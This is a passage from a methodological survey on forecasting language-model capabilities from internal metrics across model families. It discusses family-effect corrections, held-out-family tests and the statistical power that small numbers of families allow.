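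The metric tracked the generalisation gap, which is the loss on new data minus the loss on training data, on most tasks. On the molecular tasks the correlation was between 0.16 and 0.35 after controlling for architecture and learning rate. But when Nagarsekar and colleagues chose networks by the metric instead of by validation loss, the improvement was statistically significant on only one of the four main datasets, a set of variants of the protein amylase, where the metric did better in all 20 repetitions. The network typically chosen there had 99.8% of its units permanently switched off and gave almost the same prediction for every input. Units that are switched off have zero activation, so a network that had learned almost nothing got an excellent score. When they excluded such networks, the advantage was no longer significant.

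Combining the metric with validation loss gave better choices on three of the datasets and worse ones on the fourth, a protein dataset. On that dataset, validation loss was almost useless for ranking the networks, and choosing the network with the fewest parameters worked better than using validation loss.

This happens partly because loss on new data is training loss plus the gap. If network P has a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.20, and network Q has 0.25 and 0.10, a metric that measures the gap perfectly will rank Q first, although P has the lower loss on new data, 0.30 against 0.35. Similarly, an internal metric that tracks one component of capability can misrank two language model families that also differ in another component. The collapsed networks are probably less relevant, because they had no normalisation layers, and dead units are more common without them.

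The frozen plan also lets readers see which findings came after it. Nagarsekar and colleagues list their departures from the plan, including the rule for excluding collapsed networks. Because they wrote that rule after seeing the amylase result, they kept the original analysis as the main one. A record like this seems at least as necessary in a survey of language models, where the choice of layer, formula or divisor can change the sign of a correlation.

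### What each correction needs from a new family

Forecasters can try to remove family effects before pooling data across families. The corrections differ mainly in what information they require from a family that wasn't in the fit.

| Correction | Needed from the new family | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Division by width | Each model's width | Assumes that the metric grows in proportion to width |
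| Standardising within the family | The metric for several models | Removes the family's level |
| Reference scale | Reference measurements on the model itself | Assumes that the reference points mean the same in every family |
| Family intercept | The capability of at least one model | Assumes a shared slope |
| Family intercept and slope | The capability of at least two models, preferably far apart | Leaves little to forecast in a small family |

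Dividing by width has the fewest requirements, but it can reverse the sign of a relation, as it did in the surveys. This also happened in the circuit study, where the maximum information that Pythia's hidden states carried about token frequency rose from 0.73 bits in the 70-million-parameter model to 1.13 bits in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but fell from 0.0014 to 0.0006 bits per dimension of width.

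To standardise a metric within a family, a researcher subtracts the family's average from each value and divides by the family's standard deviation. In the example with families A and B, both sets of metric values become −1, 0 and 1. A line fitted to A then predicts 32, 30 and 28 for B, whose real scores are 52, 50 and 48. Every prediction is 20 points too low, and guessing A's mean score for every model in B would give the same average error. Standardising discards the differences between families, which helps when testing whether a metric rises with capability inside families, but a forecast for a new family depends on those differences.

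A reference scale keeps the level of a measurement and expresses it relative to fixed reference points. A copy of the model with random weights can serve as the lower point. An upper point is harder to find because it would have to represent the same capability in every family.

*Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) works out a more elaborate reference scale for a different problem, predicting how a model will respond to training. The method applies the same small reference interventions to every family. A new family's responses to them give a calibration matrix $\widehat{B}_\star$. The older families, whose responses to the training of interest $u$ are known, supply a shared vector $\widehat{a}_u$. The forecast for the new family is

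$$\widehat{r}_\star(u) = \widehat{B}_\star\,\widehat{a}_u .$$

The paper proves an upper limit on the error, which is the sum of four sources: noise in the new family's calibration, departures from the linear model, disagreement among the older families, and the distance between the new family's true vector and the shared one. More careful calibration reduces the noise but can't measure that distance. Measuring it would require the new family's response to $u$, which the forecast is meant to predict.

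The same idea could work for probes. A researcher might train probes for a fixed set of reference properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, in every family, and then express each truthfulness score relative to the scores of those probes. This would not require known capability scores for the new family. But the forecast would still assume that truthfulness relates to the reference properties in the new family as it does in the old ones, and the researcher couldn't test that assumption with the reference measurements alone.

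Family intercepts and slopes are the standard statistical answer. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual knowledge tests, uses them to relate a model's accuracy $\pi_m$ to its parameter count $P_m$. Without the terms for the language and the individual question, its regression is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\pi_m) = \beta_0 + b_{0,f} + (\beta_1 + b_{1,f})\log P_m .$$

The logit is the log-odds of a correct answer. Each family $f$ deviates from the average intercept by $b_{0,f}$ and from the average slope by $b_{1,f}$. The regression assumes that these deviations follow a bell curve centred on zero. A forecaster could replace $\log P_m$ with an internal metric.

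For a family outside the fit, the best guess for both deviations is zero, and the forecast should be wide. Suppose the intercepts of known families have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale. A new family whose predicted accuracy is 50% would then have a 95% range of 27% to 73% from uncertainty in the intercept alone. Testing one of its models narrows this range a great deal. In the example, shifting A's line up by 28 points to match B1's score of 52 predicts B2 and B3 exactly, but only because the two invented families have the same slope.

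The family label can be too coarse for a forecast fitted across families. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how tree-like the distances between hidden states are. Among models of similar size, the typical value ranged from 0.43 for a Llama 3 model to 0.63 for a Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics, while size shifted it by only about 0.03. But on programming problems, the mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5 differed by 0.26, so one intercept for Qwen2.5 could not fit both.

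### The held-out-family test

A convincing test has to leave out one whole family at a time and compare the metric with ways of making the same forecast that take less work.

1. Fix the metric, layer, text positions, formula and any divisor in advance, using models that will not appear in the test.
2. Group models by descent. Fine-tuned, distilled or retrained versions belong with the model they came from, whatever their names.
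3. For each family in turn, fit the forecasts on all the other families. Use compute alone, benchmarks alone, the metric alone, and benchmarks with the metric added.
4. Predict the left-out family's results on the downstream task. Do this once without using any of its downstream results, and once with the result of a single model, which sets the family's intercept.
5. Report the error for each family, then average over families, so that a developer with many models doesn't dominate.
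6. Say beforehand how much smaller the error has to be for the metric to count as useful.

The regression with everything in it is

$$y_m = \alpha + \beta x_m + \gamma^{\top} S_m + a_f + \varepsilon_m ,$$

where $y_m$ is the downstream result on the log-odds scale, $x_m$ the internal metric, $S_m$ the model's capabilities as measured by benchmarks, $a_f$ the family's intercept and $\varepsilon_m$ the error. For a left-out family with no known results, $a_f$ is zero. If the metric only stands in for the family's identity, $\beta$ may be large in the fit, but the forecasts for left-out families will not improve.

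Compute alone is a weak baseline for forecasting an unseen family. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out that a fitted exponent describes one model family over the fitted range, and that a new training protocol can change the slope and the floor of the curve. The forecaster has to use the other families' average curve, or shift it to fit one known model.

Benchmarks alone are much harder to beat, since the forecasting step in Ruan and colleagues' law has no family-specific term. But benchmarks have family effects too. *Position* argues that nobody can claim measurement invariance for a benchmark such as MMLU when developers have fine-tuned their models to different degrees on different data. An internal metric can therefore be useful without being invariant, as long as it reduces the error that benchmarks leave in families the fit has never included.

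The measured error depends heavily on whether a researcher leaves out one model or a whole family. In the example, leaving out one model at a time and refitting the pooled line gives a typical error of about 7.5 points. Leaving out family B and fitting on A gives predictions of 24, 22 and 20 for scores of 52, 50 and 48, an error of 28 points on every model. Guessing A's average for all three would have been more accurate.

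*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's parameter count from its accuracy on factual questions (its "probes" are questions, not classifiers). It fits the relation on 93 open models and tests it by leaving out one model at a time. The typical estimate is off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% of estimates are within a factor of two. The largest errors cluster by family. The method overestimates the size of the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.3 by a factor of about 3.5 to 4.2, and underestimates several small Qwen models by a factor of about three. Each test kept other models from the same family in the fit, so leaving out the whole family would probably have given larger errors.

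Two studies have tested predictions of benchmark scores on model families left out of the fit. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) chooses five benchmarks and uses them to predict a model's scores on the rest. On most of its datasets, predictions were worse for a left-out family than in ordinary cross-validation. The drop in accuracy varied widely between families. On MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into vectors, the R² was 0.87 for models from one developer and 0.32 for those from another. The paper adds that its MMLU figures understate the drop, because it assigned families by model name, which left fine-tuned models with uninformative names in the fit. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) predicts a full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. It tested this by leaving out Qwen, Google, IBM Granite, Meta Llama and 01.AI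 models in turn. Its preferred method remained the best, although its lead over some other methods was within the margin of error.

A search of recent preprints found no study that runs this test with probe scores, SAE metrics or complexity measures. The closest is probably *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses 80 metrics to rank 18 models from different families on six benchmarks. The metrics take less than five minutes to compute, compared with about two hours for a full evaluation. Most of the 80 went unused, and loss on ordinary text was a weak guide to the ranking across families. The study holds out two benchmarks at a time but keeps every family in the fit, so it tests whether the metrics carry over to a new task, not to a new family.

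### How many families are enough

With $n$ independent models, a correlation reaches p < 0.05 only if it exceeds

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}},$$

where $t$ is the critical value of Student's t distribution, about 2.45 for eight models. The threshold depends heavily on what counts as independent.

| Independent observations | Where the number comes from | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
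| 5 | Pythia sizes in the circuit study | 0.88 |
| 8 | models in Chakraborty and colleagues' survey | 0.71 |
| 14 | families in Kim's survey | 0.53 |
| 58 | models in Kim's survey | 0.26 |

Models from one family resemble each other, so the effective number of independent observations in Kim's survey is between 14 and 58. Even a statistically significant correlation is imprecise when there are few models. For example, an observed correlation of 0.71 across eight models is compatible with a true correlation from about 0 to 0.94. A researcher needs about 29 independent observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and no survey described here includes that many families.

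Trying many metrics makes a strong correlation even more likely to arise by chance. If a researcher computed 80 unrelated, useless metrics on 18 models, there would be about an even chance that at least one would have a correlation with capability above 0.6 in absolute value. Real metrics overlap, so this chance would be smaller, but it is still a good reason to choose the metric on different models from those used to test it.

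When a held-out-family test has few families, a consistent result can occur by chance. Suppose that adding an internal metric to benchmarks makes no real difference, so it lowers the error in each left-out family with a probability of one half. With five families, the error would change in the same direction in all five 6% of the time. With 14 families, the metric would have to help in at least 12 to reach p < 0.05. A test that uses the size of the change as well as its direction can be more sensitive, but a few unusual families would then have more influence. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* gives no confidence intervals for its families, on the grounds that they are too few and too unlike each other.

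The most valuable additions are small families from developers with unusual training recipes, and matched suites such as Pythia and Mamba, where a researcher can tell why a forecast failed. More models from developers already included would help little.

### Closed models

Every family in such a test would have to be open, because outsiders can't compute an internal metric for a closed model. They can place a closed model on a benchmark scale, as Ruan and colleagues did with GPT-4, or estimate its size from factual questions, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* does. For a forecast based on SAE features, the developer or an evaluator with access would have to compute the metric, using the same protocol and texts as for the other models so that the values are comparable.

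This matters most where the strongest closed models are ahead of every open one, because a relation fitted on open models then has to carry over to a new family and a higher level of capability at the same time. Leaving out families at random doesn't test that combination. A stricter test would fit the relation on the weaker open families and predict only the strongest. This resembles how Ruan and colleagues split their models by compute, except that no family would fall on both sides of the split. Even so, researchers could check the relation at the closed models' level of capability only once an open family had reached it.
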